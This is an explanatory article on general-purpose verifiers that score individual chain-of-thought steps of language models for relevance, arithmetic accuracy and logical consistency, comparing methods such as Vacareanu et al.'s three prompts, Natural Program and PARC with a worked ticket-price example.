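# General-purpose verifiers for the reasoning steps of language models: relevance, mathematical accuracy and logical consistency

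## What is a step verifier, and what makes one general-purpose?

A step verifier is a program, usually itself a language model, that scores one step of another language model's written reasoning. Language models solve many problems better when they write out their reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, but any step can contain a mistake. People use step scores to choose between several attempts at the same problem, and developers also use them as a training signal. A verifier is general-purpose if it applies the same criteria to any subject.

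*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (Vacareanu et al., 2024) proposes the idea under that name and illustrates it with a word problem. Concert tickets cost 40 dollars each. Mr. Doe buys 10, and Mr. Benson buys 12 and gets 5% off every ticket beyond the tenth. The task is to find how much Mr. Benson pays. Twelve tickets come to 480 dollars, less 2 dollars on each of two tickets, so the answer is 476. The sample solution also ends at 476, so someone who checked only the last line would accept it, but the steps contain three errors. The solution works out Mr. Doe's bill, which isn't needed, then gives the discount as 2 cents a ticket one line after giving it as 2 dollars, and later computes 480 − 2 × 2 as 478.

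### Reasoning chains and where to cut them

A reasoning chain is everything a model writes between the question and the final answer, divided into steps. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi et al., 2024) represents it as r = s₁, …, sₙ, where the model generates each claim sᵢ based on the claims before it. The paper counts a chain as correct only if every step is correct. This standard is harder to meet in longer chains. If each step had an independent 98% chance of being correct, a 20-step chain would be entirely correct only about two-thirds of the time.

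Models do not reliably mark where one step ends and the next begins, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing the text. Vacareanu and colleagues end a step at each line break, as Uesato, Kushman and colleagues did in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). According to *PDCR* (2026), a paper on rewarding the steps of models that reason about images, the most common rule starts a new step at each line break or sentence end. Other options listed in *TRACES* (2026) are paragraph breaks, special separator tokens, jumps in the model's uncertainty, and having a second model divide the text. *TRACES* reports no agreement in the literature on what a step is.

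How a solution is divided into steps matters because a verifier can only judge what it receives. A step that is too short may contain only half an equation, while one that is too long puts several claims under a single score, and any of them might be wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes trained verifiers that give sound partial steps lower scores just because the solution was split in an awkward place. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran into both problems while building *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step. Some models started new paragraphs constantly and others hardly at all, so the team removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones. That model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

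Two experiments on related problems give an idea of how much the method of splitting a chain of thought into steps can matter. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, split chains at blank lines and excluded any chain with fewer than two usable steps. On GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, this excluded 14.0% of problems for one model and none for another. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained models to drop unimportant steps, splitting the text into blocks of fixed length. The trained model solved 83.6% of a 500-problem mathematics test with blocks of 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 86.5% with blocks of 350. Neither experiment tested a step verifier, but a verifier also takes as input text that has been split in this sort of way.

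Some recent work divides the text by meaning instead. *StepWiser* (2025) has a language model group lines that serve one purpose and start a new group when the purpose changes, for example from solving for a variable to checking the answer. In *AbductionBench* (2026), the model that divides the text must keep any numbering or bullets the chain already has, and makes each inference a step only where there are none. Dividing by meaning is probably closer to what a human marker would do, but it requires a second model that can make its own mistakes. Because methods of division differ, a figure such as "5% of steps are wrong" is comparable between studies only if they divide the text the same way.

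### Right answers, wrong steps

The ticket problem is invented, but real cases are common, especially on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues counted how many solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On two sets of olympiad-level problems, it was 32.2% and 51.8%.

Those solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, but newer models also reach right answers through false steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. A model can still reach the right answer if it has memorised it, guesses luckily or makes two errors that cancel. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to count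 defects in one model's solutions to a 2026 mathematics competition. It found an average of 0.99 defects per solution when the answer was right (0.17 of them fatal) and 4.86 when it was wrong (2.31 fatal). Because models did the counting, the absolute numbers are less trustworthy than the gap between them.

One contrasting result comes from *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022). People read solutions to 100 GSM8K questions that the model had answered correctly in all three of the solutions compared. They found no incorrect steps, though 40% of the randomly chosen solutions contained redundant ones. Questions a model gets right three times out of three are likely to be easy for it, so this result is reasonably consistent with the 3.5% above.

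A wrong step also does not always invalidate the argument. Reasoning models write long chains in which they often make an error and later abandon or correct it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) estimates that about 89% of step errors are not used in reaching the final answer. In 40% of these cases the model had switched to a different strategy, and in a third it had corrected the error. Judging a chain by its worst step therefore suits the short chains of 2022 better than these long ones. Yeadon and colleagues sensibly count a false claim made while trying an approach as an error, but not the abandoned attempt itself.

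### Scoring a solution, scoring a step

An outcome verifier gives a whole solution one score and is trained only on whether the final answer was right. A step verifier scores each step, so it can show where a solution fails. One could also ask a language model whether a whole chain is sound. When Ling and colleagues (2023) tried this with ChatGPT in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the model's accuracy was 50% on most datasets because it answered "Correct" to most chains whatever they contained. They therefore split the task into steps. Models have improved a great deal since then.

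Verifiers also differ in where their standards come from. A prompted verifier is an ordinary language model with written instructions on what to check. It can be moved to a new subject without retraining, but its accuracy is limited by how well the model interprets the instructions. A trained verifier, usually a process reward model that scores each step, learns from labelled examples. It may learn patterns that nobody thought to write down, including quirks of its training data.

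### How verifiers outgrew a single dataset

The first well-known verifier of this family judged whole solutions to one kind of problem. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released the GSM8K dataset and trained a model to score solutions to its problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on the labelled solutions. At test time, the system generated 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. They recognized that solutions that reached the right number by bad reasoning were labelled as correct in the training data.

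Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. By combining supervised training, reinforcement learning and a learned verifier, they cut the share of right-answer solutions containing a wrong step from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%. The verifier's judgements agreed more with the human step labels than with its own training labels, even though it was trained only on final answers. The team warned that this might be peculiar to GSM8K, the only dataset they used, because finding annotators with the right expertise is expensive.

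Li and colleagues labelled steps without annotators by comparing the intermediate results in wrong solutions with those in correct ones. If a step in a wrong solution had no equivalent in any correct solution, they labelled it and every step after it as bad. The method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 83.2% and also worked on commonsense and kinship questions. But each task needed its own verifier, trained on 1,000 questions with known answers.

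Earlier methods needed adapting to each dataset, so Vacareanu and colleagues proposed prompted verifiers whose instructions stay fixed across arithmetic, commonsense and symbol puzzles. "General-purpose" here means that one can use the same verifier on different tasks without rewriting its instructions. It doesn't imply that the verifier works equally well on every subject, which has to be tested by experiment.

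### The criteria, and their confusing names

Vacareanu and colleagues set three conditions for a step. Relevance means that the step helps to answer the question. Mathematical accuracy means that every calculation written out in it is correct. Logical consistency means that it contradicts no earlier step. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose the second line of the ticket solution read "Mr. Benson's discount is 12 × 2 = 24 dollars". The step is relevant, the multiplication is right and it contradicts no earlier step, but it is still wrong because the discount covers only two tickets. It fails the stronger condition of validity, which requires a step to follow from the question and the earlier steps.

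The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts existing criteria differently, into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. Groundedness, which the published version calls factuality, is agreement with the question and any documents supplied with it. Utility is a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. A step that falsely states that Albert Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76.

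| Demand on the step | Name in Vacareanu and colleagues | Nearest category in Lee and Hockenmaier |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to answer the question | Relevance | Utility, loosely |
| Calculations are correct | Mathematical accuracy | Validity |
| Contradicts no earlier step | Logical consistency | Validity, in its weakest form |
| Follows from the question and earlier steps | None | Validity, in its strong form |
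| Agrees with the question and documents | None | Groundedness |
| Uses nothing that earlier steps left unexplained | None | Coherence |

Papers define "coherence" differently. For Lee and Hockenmaier, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if the 42 has not been explained, even when the step is valid because a patient reader could work out where the number came from. Vacareanu and colleagues at one point call their third condition "Logical Coherence" but define it as the absence of contradiction. Other authors treat coherence as a part of validity. A high coherence score in one paper may therefore be no evidence of coherence as another paper defines it.

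"Relevance" also has more than one meaning. Some authors call a step irrelevant only when it strays from the topic. Under that definition, the step about Mr. Doe's bill is relevant because it concerns the same concert at the same price. It is irrelevant if a step must help answer the question to count as relevant. Redundancy is a separate property, since a second line stating that 12 × 40 = 480 is relevant but could be deleted without loss. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* scores steps on validity and redundancy but not relevance. Utility often means the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. A step that miscalculates Mr. Benson's discount lowers that chance but is still relevant.

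### Measuring a verifier

Accuracy is the share of judgements a verifier gets right, and it is misleading when errors are rare. If 5 of 100 steps are wrong, a verifier that approves everything scores 95% but catches no errors. A verifier that catches 4 of the 5 errors and raises 6 false alarms scores only 93%.

Macro-F1 ranks the two verifiers correctly. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes of step, correct and wrong, so the 5 wrong steps together count as much as the 95 correct ones. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of steps the verifier put in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of steps belonging to the class that the verifier found), and it is low if either is low. The verifier that approves everything has an F1 of 0.97 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.49. The second verifier has 0.96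 and 0.53, for a macro-F1 of 0.75.

First-error F1 comes from *ProcessBench*. The verifier must identify the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier correctly identifies that step and the share of error-free solutions it passes. Unlike the usual F1, it doesn't use precision or recall. If the shares are 60% and 90%, the score is 72%. If a verifier produces a probability for each step, researchers also need a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that falls below 0.5 as the predicted error.

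Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because later steps are hard to mark. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 and then does correct algebra with it, it is unclear whether the later lines should count as right or wrong. Even the first error can be hard to locate. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mostly because no three of up to five experts could agree, so a score on *ProcessBench* measures performance on the clearer cases.

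Best-of-N accuracy instead measures how useful a verifier is for choosing among solutions. A model writes N solutions to each problem, the verifier picks the one it rates highest, and the score is the share of problems where that solution has the right final answer. The score depends heavily on the model that wrote the solutions, since at least one of them must have the right answer for the verifier to pick it. Increasing N does not always help. Cobbe and colleagues saw gains up to 400 solutions and a decline after that, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Because only the final answer counts, the ticket solution would be scored as a success despite its three bad steps.

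## How is a step checked for relevance, arithmetic and consistency?

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* checks each step with three prompts, one each for relevance, mathematical accuracy and logical consistency. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model from 2023, both writes the solution and answers these prompts. The prompts include different amounts of the problem, which largely determines what errors each can catch.

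| Verifier | What the model receives | What the model does | When the step scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Question, earlier steps, current step | Judges whether the step adds information that helps to solve the problem | The reply calls the step irrelevant |
| Mathematical accuracy | Current step only, after 20 worked examples | Copies out each calculation as structured data | A program finds a calculation false |
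| Logical consistency | Earlier steps, current step | Judges whether the step contradicts an earlier one | The reply reports a contradiction |

### The relevance prompt

The model receives the problem, the solution so far and the new step. If the step is relevant, the model should output "yes, the solution is relevant". Otherwise it should output no and an explanation of which steps failed. Software converts a reply such as "not relevant" to 0 and a favourable one to 1.

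The wording is a little ambiguous, because the instructions are to evaluate a "draft solution" and name the steps that failed, but the last line is about evaluating only the draft step. A model could reasonably mark down a good step because an earlier one was irrelevant. Vacareanu and colleagues also acknowledge that relevance is subjective. They mainly want to catch clear cases of irrelevance, such as a step that digresses into speculation.

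Relevance scores can be wrong even in clear cases. Each problem in the Coinflip dataset describes a coin that starts heads up and a series of people who either flip it or leave it alone. The solver has to say which side is up at the end. Steps noting that somebody did not flip the coin received lower relevance scores on average, although a solver has to account for everyone in the list. Falcon may have scored these steps lower because not flipping the coin changes nothing.

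### The arithmetic prompt

The arithmetic check has two stages. First, the language model copies every calculation in the step into JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with separate fields for the left-hand side, the operator and the right-hand side. An ordinary program then evaluates both sides and compares them. For the fifth line of the ticket solution, the model should produce something like this:

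`{"lhs": "480 - 2*2", "op": "=", "rhs": "478"}`

The program works out that the left side is 476, compares it with 478 and returns false. The language model doesn't have to do the calculation, but it must copy it accurately. The prompt therefore forbids further calculations and any numbers that don't appear in the step. If the step contains no explicit calculation, the model should return nothing.

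Vacareanu and colleagues included 20 worked examples because Falcon had trouble producing valid structured output without them. Some of the examples contain no calculation, and some contain a wrong one. In one, a line gives 87 − 32 as 40, and the example's answer keeps the 40. If the model corrected the result to 55, the program would miss the error it is meant to find.

Because new expressions are banned, the verifier can miss errors that are stated in words. If a step says "half of 48 is 23", writing it as 48/2 = 23 would introduce an expression that isn't in the text, so a model that followed the instructions strictly would leave the calculation out. To save computing time, the team ran this verifier only on its three mathematics datasets.

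### The consistency prompt

To check consistency, the model acts as a critical teaching assistant who reads a student's answer line by line and looks for contradictions. It receives the earlier steps and the latest one. The prompt ends mid-sentence with "we can conclude that the Last Step is". The model completes the sentence, and software reads the verdict from the completion.

The prompt for the consistency check doesn't include the question. If the first line of a solution gives the ticket price as 50 dollars, that line passes even if the question gives a different price, because there is no earlier line for it to contradict. Later lines that use 50 dollars then agree with the first.

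The model's replies vary between runs, so the team samples several replies to a prompt and averages the resulting 0s and 1s. The team adds a fourth score based on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the wording of a step.

### The ticket problem, line by line

Mr. Benson buys 12 tickets at 40 dollars and gets 5% off each ticket beyond the tenth, so he owes 476 dollars. The table shows the verdicts an ideal verifier would give if it applied the three criteria literally to each line of the sample solution. It does not show Falcon's replies.

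| Line of the solution | Relevant? | Calculation correct? | Consistent with earlier lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mr. Doe paid 10 × 40 = 400 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Without the discount, Mr. Benson paid 12 × 40 = 480 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. His discount was 2 × (40 − 38) = 4, or 2 dollars a ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. So his discount was 0.02 dollars a ticket | Yes | No calculation | No, line 3 says 2 dollars |
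| 5. With the discount, he paid 480 − 2 × 2 = 478 | Yes | No, the result is 476 | No, line 4 says 0.02 dollars |
| 6. Therefore he paid 476 | Yes | No calculation | No, line 5 says 478 |

Vacareanu and colleagues mark one fault each in lines 1, 4 and 5 and none in line 6. Taken literally, though, their consistency criterion is also violated by line 6, the correct answer, because it contradicts the wrong total just before it. Line 5 similarly contradicts line 4 by returning to the correct discount of 2 dollars a ticket.

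When two steps conflict, the consistency check always penalises the later one, even if the earlier one is wrong. This rule is reasonable for a short solution that goes wrong once. It suits the long, self-correcting chains of newer models less well, because a step that corrects a mistake also contradicts it and would be penalised.

### A wrong step that passes all three checks

Suppose a model wrote this shorter solution instead:

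1. A discounted ticket costs 40 × 0.95 = 38 dollars.
2. Mr. Benson bought 12 tickets, so he paid 12 × 38 = 456 dollars.

The second line is wrong by 20 dollars because it applies the discount to all 12 tickets rather than the last two, but it still meets each criterion. It is relevant because it is about what Mr. Benson paid. The arithmetic check extracts 12 × 38 = 456, which is true, and doesn't test whether 12 was the right number to multiply by. The line also agrees with line 1, the only other text in the consistency prompt. That prompt leaves out the question, which is the only place the rule about the tenth ticket appears.

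The relevance prompt does include the question, so a capable model might reject the line at that check because a wrong total doesn't help to solve anything. That would be lucky, since it depends on reading "helps to solve the problem" broadly. A verifier that applied the criterion as the earlier examples suggest would accept the line.

Adding the question to the consistency prompt would deal with this particular mistake, since charging 38 dollars for every ticket contradicts the stated terms of the discount. But a solution could correctly reach 476 and then continue, "With the 10-dollar booking fee, he paid 486 dollars." The new line is unjustified because the question mentions no booking fee, but it contradicts nothing because the question doesn't rule one out.

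The paper's annotators worked to a stricter standard than the prompt. They were told to compare each step with the problem statement as well as with earlier steps, and their instructions defined a consistent step, in most cases, as one whose conclusions follow logically from its assumptions. Under those instructions, both the 456-dollar line and the booking fee are inconsistent. Less than 2% of the errors the annotators marked fell outside the three principles, but that figure relies on their broad idea of consistency, so it doesn't mean that the three prompts can catch 98% of errors.

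### "Does not contradict" and "follows from"

To state the difference in logical terms, let s be a step and let P be everything s may rely on, such as the question and the earlier steps.

- s contradicts P if P and s cannot both be true.
- s follows from P if P and the negation of s cannot both be true.

Many statements neither follow from P nor contradict it. For example, the question could be true whether or not there was a booking fee. A consistency check passes such statements, while a validity check rejects them. Validity is the stronger condition as long as P doesn't contradict itself. If P contradicts itself, as it does after line 4 of the ticket solution, then in classical logic every statement follows from it, so checking whether a step follows from everything so far is no longer useful.

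*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) makes the same distinction between a claim that doesn't follow and one that is provably false. Its example of a claim that doesn't follow is "Sarah lives in Philadelphia", which may well be true but isn't entailed by premises that never mention where she lives. The paper's method, ARES, scores each claim from 0 to 1 on how reliably the claims before it entail it. A low score indicates a likely error, and an unsupported claim can score lower even if nothing contradicts it.

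Requiring validity also has a drawback, because ordinary reasoning leaves things out. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gives the example of asking how many apples a man eats in November if he eats 4 a day. A solver will multiply by 30 without being told how long November is, but a verifier that required a stated premise for every number would reject this step. Ling and colleagues therefore let steps use common knowledge, and they expect the verifier to flag a step that gives November 29 days.

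### Giving the verifier only the premises

Ling and colleagues also introduced the main alternative to the three-prompt design, which gives the verifier a step and only the statements that step relies on. When ChatGPT judged whole chains, it approved nearly all of them. They suspected that irrelevant text was distracting it, since most of a long solution doesn't affect whether any one step is right.

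Their method begins with how the solver writes. A worked example teaches it a format called Natural Program, in which it first numbers the facts in the question and then begins each step with the numbers of the statements it uses. The ticket problem might look like this:

- #1. A ticket costs 40 dollars.
- #2. Mr. Benson bought 12 tickets.
- #3. He gets 5% off each ticket beyond the tenth.
- #4. How much did Mr. Benson pay?
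- #5 (by #1, #3). A discounted ticket costs 40 × 0.95 = 38 dollars.

To check step #5, the verifier receives #1, #3 and #5, plus an instruction to double-check the reasoning and end with "yes" or "no". A chain counts as valid only if every step passes.

A worked example in the verification prompt guides the model through three checks. The model looks for a source for every number in the step (grounding), looks for errors of logic (reasoning) and redoes the arithmetic (calculation). If the step fails any check, the answer is "no". Compared with the prompts of Vacareanu and colleagues, this one has the model judge directly whether the step is justified, but it leaves the arithmetic to the language model. The worked example also wrongly accepts the number 5 as given, though the facts supplied say that Alice has 2 apples.

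Ling and colleagues tested the method with ChatGPT on six datasets covering arithmetic, dates and letter puzzles. For each dataset, they used 50 sound and 50 flawed examples, as judged by human annotators.

| What ChatGPT received | Sound examples accepted | Flawed examples rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once, two worked examples | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step with all premises, one worked example | 66% | 48% | 57% |
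| One step with cited premises, no worked example | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| One step with cited premises, one worked example | 85% | 54% | 69% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in their premises, so comparing them gives the cleanest test of the idea. Keeping only the cited premises raised average accuracy from 57% to 69%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 60% to 84%. Accuracy did not improve on Last Letters, a puzzle about joining the final letters of words, where each step builds on all the earlier ones and there is little to cut.

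In the third row, ChatGPT had the same context, restricted to the premises, but no worked example of a careful check. It scored only 53%, barely better than guessing, so it needed the example as well as the shorter context.

Even the best version missed almost half of the flawed examples. In one case, a step used a figure of 240 hours that appeared nowhere in the premises. The model detected this but passed the step anyway, on the mistaken ground that 240 could be calculated from a given number. In another case, it rejected a correct step because it failed to find the number 120, although the premises plainly contained it. It also failed to detect that the solver had misread a question about pennies, converting 10 quarters into 250 pennies although the question was about coins.

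The verdicts on the separate checks are less dependable than the final yes or no, and they can mislead readers about what kind of error a step contains. In an example that Ling and colleagues present as a success, ChatGPT correctly rejected a step about car sales. But it marked the step as failing the calculation check because the reasoning was wrong, even though it had just confirmed that 15 × 2 = 30.

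The method also depends on accurate citations. In one solution, the solver correctly subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only the statement containing the 0.35. The verifier followed the rules of the format in rejecting the step, even though the answer was correct. A missing citation could also hide an error. Suppose the next line of the ticket solution were "#6 (by #2, #5). He paid 12 × 38 = 456 dollars." The verifier would see that Mr. Benson bought 12 tickets and that a discounted ticket costs 38 dollars, but not the rule in #3 about which tickets qualify. A careful verifier would object that the cited statements don't establish that all 12 tickets are discounted, but a careless one could more easily miss the error than if it had read the question.

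Using the check to discard solutions slightly lowered the share of correct final answers on all six datasets, by at most about one percentage point. To understand why, Ling and colleagues examined the 8.4% of GSM8K problems where the vote between answers was close. On these problems, the check discarded 46.2% of the solutions with correct answers and 40.6% of those with wrong answers. About three quarters of the discarded solutions with correct answers did contain bad reasoning, but discarding them still removed votes for the correct answer.

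### Finding the premises afterwards

Natural Program works only if the solver writes in its format, so it can't check a solution already written in ordinary prose. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with PARC, a method in which a language model identifies the premises of each step in a finished solution before any checking starts.

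They define the premises of a step as a minimal set of earlier statements that is sufficient to verify it, so the step can no longer be verified from the set if any statement is removed. The model reads the question, the solution so far and the next step, then lists the statements that the step relies on directly. They also tried asking about each pair of steps separately. This takes far more queries, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps. It was also usually less accurate, since models tended to include indirect premises.

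PARC then runs three checks:

1. A model looks for wrong calculations in the step alone, with no other text.
2. A model receives the question, the premises and the step, and judges whether the step follows. It must assume that the premises are true.
3. A program looks for steps that passed both checks but rely on a step that failed. It labels these accumulation errors.

PARC calls a failure of the second check a "logical inconsistency", but the check tests validity more broadly, since its instructions cover invalid deductions and unsupported assumptions as well as contradictions. Because the question is always present, the 456-dollar line and the booking fee should both fail. If the solution continued "So Mr. Benson owes 456 dollars", that line would follow from the one before and count as an accumulation error. This label separates the original mistake from later lines that are wrong only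 because they rely on it.

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 607 solutions to mathematics problems from four datasets. Some had right answers, some had wrong answers, and some had errors that GPT-4o had inserted on purpose. The reference labels for premises and errors came from OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with the premise labels in 4 and the error labels in 5.

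The larger models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, found between 89% and 98% of the premises, depending on the dataset. They also listed quite a few statements that weren't premises. This matters less than missing a premise, because an extra statement gives the verifier a little more to read, while a missing premise can make a sound step impossible to verify. Replacing the models' own premises with the reference ones made little difference to error detection in most cases, so finding premises was not the main obstacle for these models.

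The researchers compared PARC with a method in which a single prompt contained the full solution so far and the model chose one of four labels. With PARC, GPT-4o's accuracy at labelling steps rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K problems and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH, the set of competition problems. Smaller models improved less reliably, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

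Results for different kinds of step help to explain the gain. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B had these accuracies:

| Kind of step | Full solution, one prompt | PARC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Contains a new error | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Inherits an earlier error | 12.0% | 57.5% |

PARC improved by far the most on inherited errors, which it identifies by tracing links between steps. The comparison therefore changes more than the amount of context, because PARC also splits one difficult question into separate ones and uses a program for part of the work. The improvement on new errors is better evidence that focused checking helps, though the prompts differ there too.

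False alarms also became more common. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH solutions with correct answers fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 96.2% to 77.9%. GPT-4o's fell less, from 98.6% to 91.8%. Some decline is expected when a verifier stops approving nearly everything, but at 51% the 8B model's warnings would be nearly useless on these problems.

### How much context to include

Later work has questioned whether the smallest set of premises is the best one. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, argue that it depends on how explicit the text's structure is. They tested a fully explicit case, a triangle of numbers in which each number is the sum of the two above it. Half of the triangles contained one wrong digit. On triangles with eight starting numbers, Qwen2.5-72B had a first-error F1 of 49.5% when it checked the whole triangle at once and 98.1% when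 it checked one addition at a time, which required only the two numbers being added as context.

For ordinary written solutions, the verifier checks a whole paragraph at a time and receives every earlier paragraph that has passed, so it doesn't need to identify premises. On the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, a collection of solutions with expert-marked errors, Qwen2.5-72B reached a first-error F1 of 75.2% this way, compared with 66.5% for PARC. On the GSM8K part, it reached 80.3%, compared with 74.1% for PARC.

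Fang and colleagues attribute PARC's lower scores to its fragile search for premises. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish this because the two methods also divide the text differently. They also took PARC's scores from a public reply by its developers instead of running PARC themselves. Ling and colleagues varied only the premises and found that fewer worked better, though their solver wrote its own citations and they used a 2023 model that may have been easier to distract. These results favour a narrow context where the dependencies are explicit, as in a sum or a solution with good citations. In loosely written prose, it seems safer to include too much than to risk leaving out something essential.

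Long reasoning traces are harder still to check. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) applied PARC's method of finding premises to 13 traces containing 2,030 sentences. Their system first sets aside sentences with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". It then looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic solver to test whether each remaining claim follows from its premises. It found 80.1% of the erroneous sentences, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt. But only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged contained errors, compared with 43.2% for the simple prompt.

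Some of those false alarms come from design choices unrelated to premises. The system flags a factual claim whenever a web search finds conflicting sources or nothing relevant, and the solver rejects any step that skips a small assumption. Chen and colleagues accept this because they built the system to direct a human reader to suspicious sentences, and the reader can dismiss a false alarm more easily than find an unflagged error. The verifier would be a poor choice for rejecting solutions automatically.

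### Premises in research mathematics

The same principle now applies to arguments far longer than a word problem. *Danus* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work on one research problem and share what they prove. An agent submits a statement with its proof and a list of the established facts the proof uses. A fresh verifier, with no memory of earlier submissions, checks the proof and can look up the cited facts. If the proof passes, the statement joins the shared collection and other agents can build on it.

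One project produced 3,157 verified facts with 8,616 links between them, an average of fewer than three citations per fact. No agent had to hold the whole argument in its context. If someone finds that a fact is wrong, the system uses the links to remove it and everything that depends on it, much as PARC traces an error through later steps.

Liu and colleagues report that the verifier accepted almost no false proofs in the problems they tried. The few it did accept either skipped some small steps or relied on a published result that was wrong, which the verifier missed because it treats cited literature as correct. This is the developers' own assessment of six case studies rather than a measured error rate, but it suggests that checking against cited premises can work well when models are strong and dependencies are carefully recorded.

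Their experience also shows that checking pieces separately can miss problems in how they fit together. When Danus turns its verified facts into a readable paper, it compresses some arguments and adds sentences to connect others. The verifier has not checked those connections, because they were never in the collection of facts, and two correct results may not quite fit together. Danus therefore sends the finished manuscript back through the verifier, as a whole if it is short enough and otherwise in self-contained parts.

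## How are step scores combined, and do they pick better answers?

Checking every step of a solution against several criteria produces dozens of separate verdicts. To choose between solutions, one has to reduce those verdicts to a single number. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* does this in three stages:

1. Software averages the 0s and 1s from repeated replies to each prompt, so a step that four replies out of five call relevant scores 0.8 for relevance.
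2. For each criterion, software takes the geometric mean of the step scores. That is, it multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root.
3. A weighted average of the criteria gives the score of the whole chain.

Suppose three steps score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 for consistency. Their geometric mean is 0.43 (the cube root of 0.08), while their ordinary mean is 0.63 and their minimum is 0.1. Vacareanu and colleagues describe the geometric mean as a milder alternative to the minimum, since one doubtful step makes a chain less likely to be right but doesn't necessarily make it wrong.

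The geometric mean stops being milder when a step scores exactly zero, because a single zero makes the product, and therefore the mean, zero. Zeros can easily occur by chance. If a model would approve a step 30% of the time, all five of its replies will reject the step about one time in six. The paper mentions no safeguard against this. A later paper on reasoning about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026), adds a small constant to every step score before taking the geometric mean.

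### Perplexity, the fourth signal

The fourth score in the weighted average is based on perplexity, or how unlikely the model finds a step's wording. For a step of n tokens with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Earlier research found that models do better on prompts with low perplexity. Vacareanu and colleagues reasoned that each step serves as part of the prompt for the next, so steps with low perplexity should lead to better solutions.

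They gave perplexity a weight of 2 and every other criterion a weight of 1, after trials on training questions from two of their datasets. Perplexity therefore makes up two fifths of the score on mathematics problems and half on other problems, where the arithmetic check isn't used.

The paper doesn't explain how perplexity is converted to the same scale as the other scores, so anyone repeating the experiment from the paper would have to guess. The other scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better, while perplexity starts at 1, has no upper limit and is better when lower. One natural conversion is to take the reciprocal, which always lies between 0 and 1. The choice of conversion affects how much perplexity counts, because even a weight of 2 has little effect if the converted scores of all the candidate chains fall between, say, 0.80 and 0.85.

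The ticket problem shows how this scheme can go wrong even with perfect verdicts. The sample solution reaches the right answer of 476 dollars, but it has at least one bad step under each of the three criteria, so all three geometric means are zero. If the perplexity score can't exceed 1, the solution's total score can't exceed 0.4. The shorter solution that wrongly reaches 456 dollars can pass all three checks, which gives it at least 0.6, so the scheme would pick the wrong answer.

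### The nine-dataset experiment

Vacareanu and colleagues had Falcon write 40 chains for each problem and compared three ways of picking one: at random, by lowest perplexity and by highest combined score. The table gives the percentage of problems where the chosen chain had the right answer.

| Dataset | Random | Lowest perplexity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 29.2 | 40.5 | 45.9 |
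| SVAMP (word problems) | 38.8 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| AddSub (word problems) | 41.0 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
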